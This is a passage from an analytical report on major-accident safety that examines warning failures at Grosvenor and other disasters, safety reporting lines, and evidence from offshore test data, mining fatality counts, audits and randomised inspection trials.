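Coal mines control methane mainly through ventilation and by draining the gas through boreholes. Queensland mines must report whenever methane reaches 2.5% of the air, half the level at which it can explode. In *Report Part II* of a state board of inquiry, Martin and Clough (2021) counted 27 such occasions at Grosvenor between July 2019 and early May 2020. The mine's own investigators had found that the underlying cause was cutting coal faster than the drainage system could remove the gas.

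The mine then opened a new coal face in March 2020. Its advisers expected 43% of the gas there to come from a seam above the coal, but the mine abandoned its plan to drain that seam and did not reassess the risk. Gas production on the new face was at least 65% higher than on the previous one. Equipment to increase drainage was on order for June.

Tyler Mitchelson, chief executive of Anglo's coal business in Australia, told the inquiry that the company had cut planned production to 100,000 tonnes a week, partly so that the mine could manage its gas. The drainage system could cope with only about 70,000 tonnes a week, so even the reduced plan exceeded its capacity by more than 40%. Mitchelson also said that he expected senior managers to slow production if necessary, but they did not do so.

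Mitchelson's expectation was sound, but nobody had turned it into a performance requirement with a figure and a trigger. Mine managers reviewed production monthly, and the mine had no daily or weekly production limit that applied when gas levels rose.

Between 1 and 3 May, senior managers at the mine exchanged emails about gas that was "almost to the point of bordering on being unmanageable". Someone asked whether to reduce mining, but nobody pursued the question. The mine's most senior manager wanted to keep cutting to get through unstable ground. On 6 May, a methane explosion severely burned five workers.

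The board of inquiry also looked at how Anglo reported gas incidents, mainly at two of its other Queensland mines, Moranbah North and Grasstree. Martin and Clough (2020), in *Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry Part I*, found three incidents there in which gas drainage or ventilation had failed as a critical control, none of which Anglo's investigators had recorded as a critical control failure. Anglo classed incidents that it had to report by law separately, below those it regarded as serious, and its written procedures did not require anyone to tell Mitchelson about the reportable ones.

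A board paper based on those investigations would have shown no failed critical controls. The inquiry nevertheless judged management systems at the two mines generally adequate, and found the witnesses competent and committed to safe mining. Such people can use the right terms and still produce a misleading report if they do not treat a gas reading above the limit as evidence that a control may have failed.

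Hopkins would count these gas readings as precursors and base part of managers' bonuses on the number. He thinks managers would find them harder to hide than other incidents because sensors record them automatically. But mines still have to report the readings, and in December 2016 government inspectors found a number of such readings at Grosvenor that the mine had not reported.

### Four kinds of failure

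In these accidents, a warning failed in one of four ways.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Never measured | Longford had no hazard study of the part that failed; Texas City had no relief study | A list of tests and studies not yet done |
| Measured but not passed up | Pike River's methane readings; the separate results of BP's refineries | Original readings, site by site |
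| Passed up but not understood | BP's injury rates; the "daily nuisance" of gas at Pike River | Someone who can explain what a figure implies about a major accident |
| Understood but not acted on | Gas at Grosvenor in May 2020 | A limit, set in advance, at which work stops |

Deepwater Horizon is harder to classify. The crew misread their measurements, and the executives, who could have read them correctly, did not ask about them. Texas City appears three times in the table and could appear a fourth, because several warnings there reached people who understood them but did too little.

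Better software helps mostly with the first two kinds. A company that measures, passes up, understands and acts on a fault with 80% reliability at each step will correct about 41% of its faults, by the same arithmetic as for the reporting chain. Perfect measurement would raise this only to 51%. If the company never acts on faults, as seems to have been the case at Grosvenor, it will correct none of them, however reliable the other three steps are.

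Investigators can usually establish whether a measurement existed and who received it, but it is much harder to prove whether the recipient understood it. The Baker Panel's phrase "did not understand or accept" leaves this question open for BP. The remedy depends on the answer, because an executive who did not understand needs an adviser or training, while one who understood and carried on needs someone with the power to object.

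### A reporting line for safety specialists

Hopkins (2022) argues in *Submission to the Inquiry into Coal Mining Industry Safety* that the way Anglo was organised contributed to the Grosvenor explosion. The company had technical experts in London, in Brisbane and at the mine, but those in Brisbane and at the mine reported to the business managers there and could only advise them.

The head of technical services in Brisbane recommended three horizontal holes to drain the seam above the new coal face. The mine's general manager agreed, but the mine later reduced the number to two in a risk assessment. Under time pressure, the mine abandoned one hole partway and never started the other.

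The mine had five ventilation officers in the 19 months before the accident. Hopkins believes, from his own enquiries, that they resigned when they realised they lacked the resources and influence to do the job. Experts from Brisbane audited the mines every six months, and the corporate centre audited them every three years. Either the audits missed the gas problem or mine managers did not act on the findings.

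Hopkins would give the specialists their own chain of command. A ventilation officer would report to a senior technical manager, and so on up to an executive director responsible for major accident risk. The officer would still work at the mine and sit in its management meetings, but the technical managers would decide the officer's pay and promotion, with no bonus for commercial results. If the officer wanted to slow production and the mine manager refused, the officer could take the dispute up the technical chain, if necessary as far as the chief executive. The executive director could also go straight to the board, which would appoint the director or confirm the appointment.

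This would let the chief executive hear both sides of the conflict between production and safety and stop mine managers from settling it alone, though the conflict would remain.

Hopkins's main evidence comes from three companies. BP reorganised itself in this way after Deepwater Horizon, putting several hundred specialists in a separate risk function. Boeing moved its engineers out of its business units' control as part of a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors after two 737 MAX airliners crashed. The independent investigation of the Brumadinho dam collapse concluded that Vale, the mine's owner, could have reduced the shortcomings behind it by having a second group of dam experts who did not report to the same executive director as the first.

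The evidence from Vale is the most useful of the three, because outside investigators had looked at how the company worked before the disaster. The changes at BP and Boeing show only what companies do afterwards, sometimes under legal pressure.

BP credits its structure for its lack of a major accident since 2010, but 12 years without one at a single company is weak evidence. In September 2022, the month of Hopkins's submission, a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, one of the five that the Baker Panel had studied. Martin and Clough also favour central control of catastrophic risk, but they cite one of Hopkins's books for it, so their support is not independent.

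There are several objections to the proposal:

- **Responsibility.** Line managers may decide that major hazards now belong to somebody else. The managers in ICMM's coal company kept checks with the line for a similar reason. A defender could answer that managers still have to keep to their budgets even though the finance department reports separately.
- **Trust.** People may say less to a colleague who can go over the mine manager's head.
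- **Distance.** Esso had moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne in 1992, and the plant lost expertise that its operators could have used. Hopkins avoids this by keeping specialists on site, although their careers would still depend on people elsewhere.
- **Size.** A company with one mine, such as Pike River Coal, may have only a handful of specialists, and its two chains of command would meet almost at once in the same chief executive.
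- **Pressure from the top.** BP's chief executive ordered the 25% cut in 1999, and Hopkins himself says that Anglo's drive for production came from London. A dispute that reaches such a chief executive may end in the same decision.

Direct access to the board answers the last objection, which is the most serious. A small company could adopt that part of the proposal without creating a department.

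A separate reporting line would probably help most when managers hold warnings back or ignore them. It would have helped less on the Deepwater Horizon, where the people watching the well misread it and the visitors had the expertise but lacked curiosity. At Grosvenor, a ventilation officer with powerful allies might have secured a decision on whether to reduce production.

### What hindsight does to a warning

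Investigators study the sites where something went wrong, but similar problems can exist without a major accident. The Baker Panel found material deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries, but only one had an explosion on the scale of Texas City. BP's auditors found common failings across 35 business units. Queensland's underground coal mines report about 100 high methane readings a year, and almost none of them precede an explosion.

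An inquiry into an accident cannot show how many other sites had alarming audits but no accident. Suppose that 100 refineries operate for ten years and two have a major accident, both after an alarming audit. If 30 of the others also had alarming audits, a manager who receives one faces about a 6% chance of an accident (2 in 32). That is three times the average and well worth acting on, but far below the near certainty that a reader of the two accident reports would imagine.

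Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Those who were told how the war ended thought that ending more likely than those who were given the same facts but not the ending. This was true even when he asked those who knew the ending to answer as if they did not.

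People wrote down real warnings about Texas City before the explosion. The CSB's investigators later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and published a little over 20 of the key ones on the day of their report. But executives in London had received those documents over three years, along with news from many other businesses.

Even the most striking warning, that someone might be killed at Texas City within 12 to 18 months, was less specific than it looks. In the previous 30 years, 23 workers had died at the refinery. If those deaths had occurred independently, the chance of at least one more in any 18 months would have been about two in three. The plan was right about the danger but did not identify the unit that would explode or the kind of explosion. This lack of detail does not excuse the executives, because a site with that record needed urgent attention whether or not an explosion was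 coming.

Inquiries also depend on what people are willing to say. Many potential witnesses in the Grosvenor inquiry claimed the privilege against self-incrimination, and the board at first had no power to make them give all their evidence. The Baker Panel's charter barred it from assigning blame, and the panel judged BP against best practice rather than the law.

The evidence for the remedies has the same limits. Hopkins's examples are companies that had disasters and whose safety specialists reported to local business managers. Nobody has counted the companies with the same reporting lines that had no disaster.

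## Records from working sites: whether checking controls goes with fewer accidents

Researchers need records from ordinary sites in ordinary years, as well as inquiries into disasters, to find out whether sites that check their controls well have fewer accidents. Regulators, mining companies and a few academics have collected such records, and some of the most detailed come from the Norwegian oil and gas industry.

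### Test results from Norwegian installations

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, known as Havtil, publishes a yearly survey of offshore risk called RNNP. For this survey, every company that produces oil and gas on the Norwegian continental shelf reports how often its safety equipment fails routine tests. The industry has set its own norm for most types of equipment. Havtil (2026) gives these results for 2025, averaged over installations:

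| Equipment | Average tests per installation | Tests failed | Industry norm | Installations outside the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 452 | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detectors | 238 | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Relief valves | 71 | 2.5% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
| Downhole safety valves, which shut a well below the surface | 86 | 1.9% | 2% | 26 of 85 |
| Riser shutdown valves, which close the pipes that connect an installation to the seabed | 19 | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
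| Blowdown valves, which release gas in an emergency to lower the pressure | 50 | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Deluge valves, which release water onto a fire | 27 | 1.2% | 1% | 12 of 73 |

The national average for downhole safety valves met the norm, but the valves on 26 of the 85 installations that tested them did not, so a director who saw only the average would not know about those installations.

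One year's result for one installation is weak evidence, though. An average installation tests its riser valves 19 times a year, so a single failure gives it a rate of 5%, far above the norm. If all 70 installations had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, about 12 would have at least one failure in a year and miss the norm. Nine missed it in 2025. But Havtil has 21 years of data for most of the equipment, and it finds large differences between installations.

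Failure rates also leave out tests that were not done. On fixed installations, the backlog of preventive maintenance nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to the highest level since 2015, and it grew at 40 of the 77 installations that reported. The backlog of safety-critical work fell somewhat, but several installations still missed their own schedules for it. Havtil could compare one of the companies' figures with its own audits, and the companies had reported less unfinished work on surfaces, fireproofing and insulation than its audits of some operators had indicated.

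In 2025, companies recorded five leaks of oil or gas faster than 0.1 kilograms a second, all in the smallest category, and 32 near-misses that could have become major accidents. Near-misses peaked at 120 in 2002 and have stayed roughly level since 2013. Havtil takes the long-term fall as a sign that companies have become better at managing risk.

The test results have not followed the same course. Riser valves failed to close increasingly often between 2015 and 2021, while near-misses stayed level. This is not very surprising, because most of the equipment in the table is on the right-hand side of the bowtie and works only after something has leaked. Even perfect gas detectors would not prevent a leak. Installations that maintain their detectors well may also maintain their pipes well, in which case test results would correlate with leaks without causing them.

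With only five leaks a year, such a link would also take a long time to detect. If the third of installations with the worst test results leaked twice as often as the others, they would have half of all leaks. But even if they leaked no more often, they would by chance have at least three of the five leaks in about one year in five. Researchers would need about 50 leaks, or ten years of records, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by then many installations would have changed their equipment, staff or owner.

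Havtil uses other evidence as well as RNNP. Its annual report for 2025 describes generally good RNNP results over time, but also rule breaches found by its inspectors and serious incidents, including the death of a worker during a lifting operation at Equinor's onshore plant at Mongstad.

### What British inspectors found offshore

Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspectors assessed the condition of safety-critical equipment in the UK offshore industry. The programme, Key Programme 3 (KP3), covered nearly 100 installations, including fixed platforms and mobile drilling rigs, according to Offshore's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007).

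HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes inspections in which two specialists and a regulatory inspector worked through standard templates, one for the company's work onshore and one for the installation. They scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or an incomplete system, green for compliance, and white if they had not tested it or had no evidence.

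The inspectors also looked at what senior managers knew. Taf Powell of the International Regulators Forum summarised the findings in Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. People across the industry did not understand well how controls and the condition of equipment keep major hazards in check, or how the decay of equipment not classed as safety-critical could affect a major accident. The most senior managers needed better indicators, because many companies focused their monitoring too much on occupational injuries and neglected the precursors of major accidents.

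According to Offshore, HSE found that many senior managers made too little use of data on equipment condition and gave maintenance too little priority. In an interview with Offshore Technology, a regulator named Walker described a gap between senior managers and offshore staff. He said managers often lacked the tools to make the necessary decisions, and that chief engineers had less influence than he would have liked.

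KP3's findings are consistent with those of the accident inquiries, and they are better evidence of how common the problem was, because inspectors did not choose installations for having had a disaster. But the scores depended partly on companies' answers to questions, and the findings about managers are judgements, not measurements of how often a manager believed that a broken valve worked. The programme also did not test whether installations with green scores later had fewer accidents.

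The offshore industry already had demanding rules when the inspections began. The industry association OGUK (2012) says that the regulations of 1992, which require each operator to make a written case that its installation is safe, "undoubtedly transformed" the industry's approach to hazards. The inspectors found these gaps more than ten years after these regulations were made.

After KP3, the government asked HSE to review the industry's progress, and trade unions and industry associations contributed, according to HSE's *Key programme final reports*. SHP, a British safety magazine, reported that HSE warned in its review that smaller companies were taking over ageing installations and often bringing in new maintenance software, which could disrupt the flow of indicators to senior managers.

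Oil & Gas Journal's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* reported that the industry spent £3 billion on the condition of its installations, so any later improvement cannot be credited to the inspections alone. A successor programme, KP4, ran from 2011 to 2013. HSE's *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations* says that KP4 examined how companies managed ageing equipment and found both strengths and areas that needed more attention. Because KP4 concentrated on ageing, its results do not show how far companies had corrected the faults found by KP3.

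### Deaths in mining

Deaths at ICMM's member companies since its 2015 guides came out are the obvious place to look for an effect of critical control management. The table combines figures from Jardim's *ICMM reports increase in fatalities among member companies* (2024), Engineering News' *ICMM reports third consecutive year of increased fatalities among member companies* and Mining Weekly's *ICMM calls for further action as fatalities among members remain relatively high* (2026).

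| Year | Deaths at ICMM member companies |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 36 |
| 2024 | 42, later revised to 43 |
| 2025 | 39 |

ICMM describes deaths as generally increasing since 2021, but in these counts 2021 was the highest of the five years and the rise begins in 2022. All five counts are also compatible with no change in the average. If deaths happened independently at a steady average of 39 a year, the count would fall between about 27 and 51 in 95% of years. Deaths that come in groups, as 13 of the 39 did in 2025, make the count vary more.

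A few companies and countries can account for much of the total. In an earlier year, when deaths fell to 43, 20 of them were at one company, Sibanye, according to Mining Journal's *ICMM member company fatalities drop YoY*. Between 2024 and 2025, deaths at members' operations in South Africa fell from 16 to six. The total fell by only four, so deaths elsewhere must have risen from 27 to 33. Membership also grew from 24 companies to 26.

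These totals don't separate companies that check their controls thoroughly from companies that only fill in the forms. In response to the 2024 deaths, ICMM announced that it would revise its guidance (International Mining, *ICMM to revise critical control management guidance following fatality rise*, 2025). That was reasonable, but if people credit the method when deaths fall and blame poor implementation when they rise, the number of deaths can never be evidence against the method.

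Some member companies have published better results. In 2022, Newmont and Rio Tinto each reported four years without a fatality and credited much of this to their work on critical controls. They may be right, but if each of 26 companies averaged one death every two years, three or four of them would go four years without one by chance.

Visits to mines can show what companies mean by critical control management. Wilkinson's *Preventing Unwanted Events* reports on Noetic's visits to a representative sample of ten underground mines, open pits and quarries in Queensland. The state's mining association and its safety commissioner sponsored the work. The visitors found good practice and room for significant improvement.

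Wilkinson works for Noetic and helped develop ICMM's original guidance, so he knows the method well but is not a neutral judge of it. Ten sites is also a small sample. Even if all ten systems had been excellent, up to a quarter of the state's other sites could have lacked an excellent one. The visits are useful for learning how the method works and fails in practice, but they don't include a comparison of accident rates at sites with and without it.

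### Selleck's research in construction

Roberta Selleck has studied critical controls at building sites, where most fatal accidents kill one person. She helped develop the Major Accident Prevention programme at Clough, an engineering contractor, after a death at a construction company in Papua New Guinea in 2013. The programme requires supervisors to check every relevant critical control each month and stop the job at once if one is missing.

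Selleck (2017), in *A step change in safety performance through critical control management*, reports that Clough introduced a critical control management programme in May and June 2016 at a South African power station with a workforce of 6,000. The project then had its lowest incident rate ever and no high-potential incidents (those that could easily have killed someone). An Australian refurbishment project went ten months without any injury.

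These results come from the company that developed the programme, and the South African project had no comparison site. The project had also had serious injuries before the programme started. Companies tend to introduce safety programmes after a bad spell, which is usually followed by a more normal one whatever the company does.

A later study, Selleck, Cattani and Hassall's *Proposal for and validation of novel risk-based process to reduce the risk* (2023), followed one Australian project for 18 months. The researchers found what they called a weak correlation, 0.528, between the programme's activities and first-aid injuries, but the sample was too small for further analysis. If they used one figure per month, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.8. The printed coefficient is positive, which would mean that months with more checks also had more first-aid injuries.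 Busy months may have had more of both, or people thinking about safety may have reported more cuts and bruises.

Others have summarised Selleck's six years of research as showing 25% fewer high-potential incidents at sites that used critical control management, and 40% to 89% more hazard reports. Her own summary of her doctoral research instead gives an 8% rise in hazard reporting and an 80% fall in high-potential incidents in organisations with mature safety management. The two sets of figures may come from different comparisons, but neither is safe to quote without knowing which sites it covers. The 80% fall applies only to organisations that were already good at managing safety, which may have had fewer incidents for other reasons.

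Selleck's research also tried to measure how often critical controls work. *Determining the Reliability of Critical Controls in Construction Projects* (2022) analysed 186 investigations of serious and fatal incidents at four companies between 2011 and 2019. Four safety professionals, one from each company, judged whether each relevant control had been in place and whether it had been adequate. By their judgement, critical controls had been in place 57% of the time, and those in place had been effective 41% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a reliability of 23%, the figure in the paper's results, although its abstract gives 42%.

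The study included only jobs that had gone wrong, which is more likely when a control is missing, so neither figure means that controls on building sites usually fail. Suppose that a control is in place on 950 of 1,000 jobs, and that an incident is 14 times as likely without it. Incidents with and without the control then occur in the ratio 950 to 700 (50 × 14), so the control was in place in about 58% of them. The study's 57% is therefore compatible with a control that was missing on only one job in 20. Hindsight may also have made the assessors harsher.

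Comparisons between types of control are probably more reliable, since the data for all of them came from the same set of incidents. Engineering controls were in place 73% of the time, against about half for the other types. In lifting operations, controls based on people's competence were in place 82% of the time but effective only 28% of the time. A dashboard that counted qualified crane operators would have shown 82% without revealing that these controls were usually ineffective.

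In AIHS's *Where organisations fail in critical risk management*, Selleck similarly says that when companies count risk assessments, they are measuring how many people take part in safety programmes, though leaders think they are measuring risk.

### Why more reports can be good news

A rise in hazard reports could mean that a site has become more dangerous or that people are noticing and reporting more of the hazards already there.

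Suppose a site has 100 hazards and workers report 20% of them, which gives 20 reports. A year later the site has 60 hazards and workers report half, which gives 30 reports. Reports have risen by 50% although the number of hazards has fallen by 40%.

In the Norwegian records, the hours of unfinished repairs on fixed installations rose in 2025, but Havtil attributes most of the increase to one operator that had started to report more types of failure. Injury reporting can be incomplete even when the law requires it. Havtil had not received the official form for 60% of the 208 offshore injuries it recorded that year, including 12 of the 23 serious ones. It learned of those injuries when it checked the quality of the data.

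A company can estimate the share of hazards that workers report by having someone else look for hazards independently. Suppose workers report 30 hazards in a month, and an outside inspector who has not seen their reports finds 20. If ten of those 20 are already on the workers' list, workers are reporting about half of the hazards, so the site has about 60. This method assumes that all hazards are equally easy to notice. In practice, workers and inspectors both notice the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher.

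High-potential incidents are somewhat harder to overlook than loose handrails, but people still have to decide which incidents count, and training can lead them to count more or fewer. A 25% fall is therefore more convincing if the person classifying the incidents does not know which sites have the programme.

### What audits change

Companies often rely on audits to check whether their other records are true. According to a summary by Peter Bateman of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, Ben Hutchinson's research found that health and safety audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and that they served more as a source of comfort than as a way to find serious problems.

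Managers can judge whether an audit does more than reassure people by looking at what its corrective actions change. Suppose an auditor at a gas plant finds no record of a relief valve's last test, and the valve has in fact rusted shut. The plant could respond by testing the valve, or by rewriting the testing procedure and emailing it to staff. Either would be listed as a completed action, but only the test would reveal the rust, so that the valve could be repaired before the next pressure surge.

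An executive could sort the last 50 completed audit actions into those that changed equipment or the way people work and those that changed only documents. Changes to documents can matter. At Texas City, the level instrument gave a false reading partly because its calibration data sheet was out of date. Correcting the sheet could have helped, but someone would still have had to recalibrate the instrument and test it.

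An audit should also be able to change what managers believe, which it can do only if a dangerous site is less likely to pass than a safe one. Suppose that 20% of a company's sites have a serious unseen fault, and that 95% of the sound sites and 80% of the faulty ones pass their audit. When a site passes, the chance that it has a serious fault falls only from 20% to about 17%, though managers may feel much safer than that small drop justifies.

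Auditors can add to the problem by asking mainly for documents, which are easier to check and to show to outsiders than working equipment. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) lists other ways audits fail, such as leaving workers out, producing paperwork only for the audit, pursuing a high score for its own sake, and using auditors who lack skill or independence. It concludes that auditing safety management systems has become a ritual, and that companies should at least treat such audits with caution.

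Critics said much the same about auditing after the 2005 disasters at Texas City and Buncefield. Allford notes this criticism in *The process safety audit* and asks whether audits are a "corporate comfort blanket".

People who work with audits tend to be more positive. In a survey described in Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety*, about 86% of respondents thought internal auditing was effective. A smaller majority thought audits offered more than a site could get by assessing itself with some help, because auditors uncover major-hazard risks the site did not know about. Only about 30% agreed that an audit had failed if a major accident followed it.

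The respondents are right that an accident does not prove that the audit was bad, because an auditor who examines a tenth of the controls will miss most of the faults in the rest. But companies then need another way to recognise a bad audit, such as having a second team repeat part of it without seeing the first team's results. A survey of opinions cannot show whether an audit was bad, particularly as Risktec is a consultancy with its own interest in the subject.

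A stronger argument for audits is that they sometimes find the right fault and nobody acts on it. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* gives the example of a 1983 audit of Piper Alpha, which recommended leaving the platform's firefighting pumps in automatic mode unless divers were working within five metres of the water intakes. The company did not follow the recommendation. The platform exploded five years later in a disaster that killed 167 people. The pumps were on manual, and staff could not reach the controls to start them.

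The Piper Alpha auditors had identified the control that would be needed and a practical way to keep it working. The Longford auditors had not told senior managers that a hazard study was missing. A company that knew only that both sites had been audited would not know that Piper Alpha needed better follow-up and Longford needed better auditors.

What executives want from an audit also matters. Dixon-Woods and Martin, who write about health care, distinguish comfort-seeking from problem-sensing. People who seek comfort want reassurance, trust their data too much, and cannot or will not look for information that might challenge the belief that all is well. Problem-sensing means actively looking for weaknesses. Executives can use the same audit report for either purpose.

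### Why good sites might look better anyway

If the sites that checked their controls most often had fewer accidents, the checks would be only one possible explanation. A competent, well-funded manager will probably also replace old pipes and keep experienced staff, and either could explain the difference. Cause can also run the other way, because a site with few breakdowns has more time for inspections.

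Researchers can allow for some of this by comparing sites of similar age, size and type of work. They can also follow the same site over several years, which removes the effect of fixed differences between sites. But a new manager may improve both the checks and the maintenance in the same month, and accident records cannot separate the two effects.

Selective publication distorts the record further. Suppose that 20 companies each average 16 high-potential incidents a year and introduce a programme that has no effect. By chance, about four of them will see a fall of 25% or more in the following year. If only those four publish their results, the published record will consist entirely of successes. Regulators' surveys avoid most of this problem because all the companies have to report, although the companies still carry out the tests themselves.

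A company could produce much better evidence from a programme it already planned to introduce. It usually cannot train 20 sites at once, so it could draw lots to decide which ten start this year and which start next year. It would also have to promise, before seeing any results, to publish them.

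## Randomised trials of management visits, inspections and audits

There seems to be no published randomised trial of critical control verification at major-hazard sites. Mining companies usually cite their own accident records, before-and-after comparisons or case studies. *Application of critical controls for fatality prevention in mining operations*, for example, describes a system of critical controls at the Sunrise Dam gold mine. It concludes that a mine can introduce such a system successfully under the right conditions, but this does not establish whether the system saves lives. A mining paper in the collection *Track 5* says that more work is needed to establish how effective the controls themselves are.

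Major accidents are too rare for most trials to use as an outcome. If better checks halved the accident rate from one in 100 plant-years to one in 200, researchers would have to follow 1,000 plants, half of them with the better checks, for more than nine years to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The existing trials come from other settings, where researchers could measure something more common: nurses' opinions, workplace injuries or pollution readings.

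### Executives on hospital wards

Many hospitals have programmes in which senior managers visit wards and ask staff about safety, much as executives tour a rig or a mine. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) tested one of these programmes in the United States. They picked 92 hospitals at random, then randomly assigned 24 of them to run the programme for 18 months. The other 68 carried on as usual.

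In each department, about four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nurse, each spent 30 minutes to two hours watching different parts of the work. They held an open meeting with the staff, then met to decide which problems to fix and who would fix them. Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving.

Tucker and Singer compared 56 departments that had the visits with 138 that did not. After adjustment for starting scores, hospital size and other differences, the visited departments' rating worsened by 0.17 points relative to the others'. The 95% margin of error runs from almost no harm to a loss of about a third of a point. A large benefit is therefore very unlikely, at least as nurses saw it.

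The managers made the visits, and they and the staff listed 1,245 problems, about 19 in each department. They acted on about 11 of those 19. Tucker and Singer suspect that the harm came from asking people for their concerns and then not dealing with enough of them. In one emergency department, a manager spent the whole staff meeting ranking the problems, which left no time to discuss solutions, and the department solved none. At another hospital, managers saw that the room where nurses prepared medicines was too small for two people. They agreed with the staff to move it, and that ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

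Departments also did better when more of the problems they solved were easy, and when senior managers took personal responsibility for more of the problems. But the hospitals made these choices themselves, so other differences between departments could explain the results. The finding on easy problems comes from only 24 departments.

The paper also appears to overstate both effects. It reports that a rise of 27 percentage points in the share of easy problems went with a gain of one point on the scale. But its coefficient of 1.00 implies a one-point gain only for a rise from 0% to 100%, so a rise of 27 percentage points would go with a gain of about 0.27. With the same correction, a rise of 23 percentage points in the share of problems with a senior manager in charge went with a gain of about 0.18, roughly what the average department lost.

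An earlier trial had found no difference. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, divided a 711-bed teaching hospital in Texas into 23 units and randomly chose 11 for visits. Each of these units had three visits, about four weeks apart, from an executive who already supervised it. The six executives asked questions such as whether there had been any near misses. Nurses then answered a survey about safety on their unit, and the average score out of 100 was 78.3 in the visited units and 77.9 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few units, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

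Thomas and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the visits improved the attitudes of nurses who attended them. Nurses who attended scored 81.0, against 74.9 for nurses in the unvisited units who had not attended a session. However, attendance was not randomised. The executives came only in the daytime, so most of the difference could be due to which shift nurses worked or whether they had time to talk. The comparison also leaves out about two-thirds of the nurses in the visited units. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) reported in *Correction* that the trial was publicly registered only after publication, so readers cannot use the register to check which comparisons were planned.

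Other studies that Tucker and Singer review are no more encouraging. Of seven hospitals that started a similar programme, only two continued it for three years. Those two reported better attitudes to safety, but nobody reported the effect on the five that stopped. At a US veterans' hospital, attitudes worsened on two visited units and improved or held steady on two others.

These results all describe nurses' opinions. The hospitals in Tucker and Singer's trial refused to share their incident records, and published clinical results from later years showed no clear link with the programme. Neither trial measured what the executives learned, which matters more for managers of major hazards. A visit could correct a chief executive's false belief about a relief valve without improving staff opinion of him or her. The long list of problems from the hospital visits suggests that they did bring information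 to senior managers, but nobody recorded how much of it was new to them.

### Inspectors sent by lottery

Inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit may have more injuries than others even if inspections prevent some. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, regulates workplace safety in the US.

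California's safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

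If both figures are right, the average injury at an inspected firm cost about 19% less (0.74 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.81). Inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. But a few very expensive injuries can make up much of the total cost, so the 26% figure is probably less reliable.

The same three researchers then studied a much larger federal lottery, in which OSHA randomly chose which workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. The workplaces had two to four times the national injury rate, and most were factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Over the year of the draw and the next three years, workplaces drawn for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. If inspections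 had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

Inspectors reached only 80% of the workplaces drawn. Each inspection they carried out led to an estimated 0.8 fewer injuries, a 4% reduction. The journal version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%.

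Part of the gap between 4% and 9% arises because, within the next three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had not been selected. The simplest adjustment for this divides the 3% by the 56-percentage-point difference between the two groups' inspection rates, which gives only about 5%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other choices in the analysis, such as the longer period. The 3% is the safer figure because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance.

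The 2023 paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. A company with major hazards cannot copy this directly, because it has too few major accidents to train a model on. It could instead predict failed control tests, which are much more common, and send its checkers where it expects the most failures. It would still need some random visits to test its predictions.

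Trials that measure injuries also provide little evidence about explosions, because injury rates are a poor guide to the state of major-hazard controls. An inspection that makes a factory fit guards to its machines can reduce injuries by 9% without fixing a rusty relief valve.

### Auditors whom the plant does not pay

The trial that most closely resembles control verification took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally, the plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator.

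Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, mostly textile factories. They drew about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
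- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with these rechecks earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Their results for suspended particles in chimney gases, a common air pollutant, differed greatly from the auditors' reports.

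| Particle readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Unannounced rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Well under the limit | 20% | 22% |

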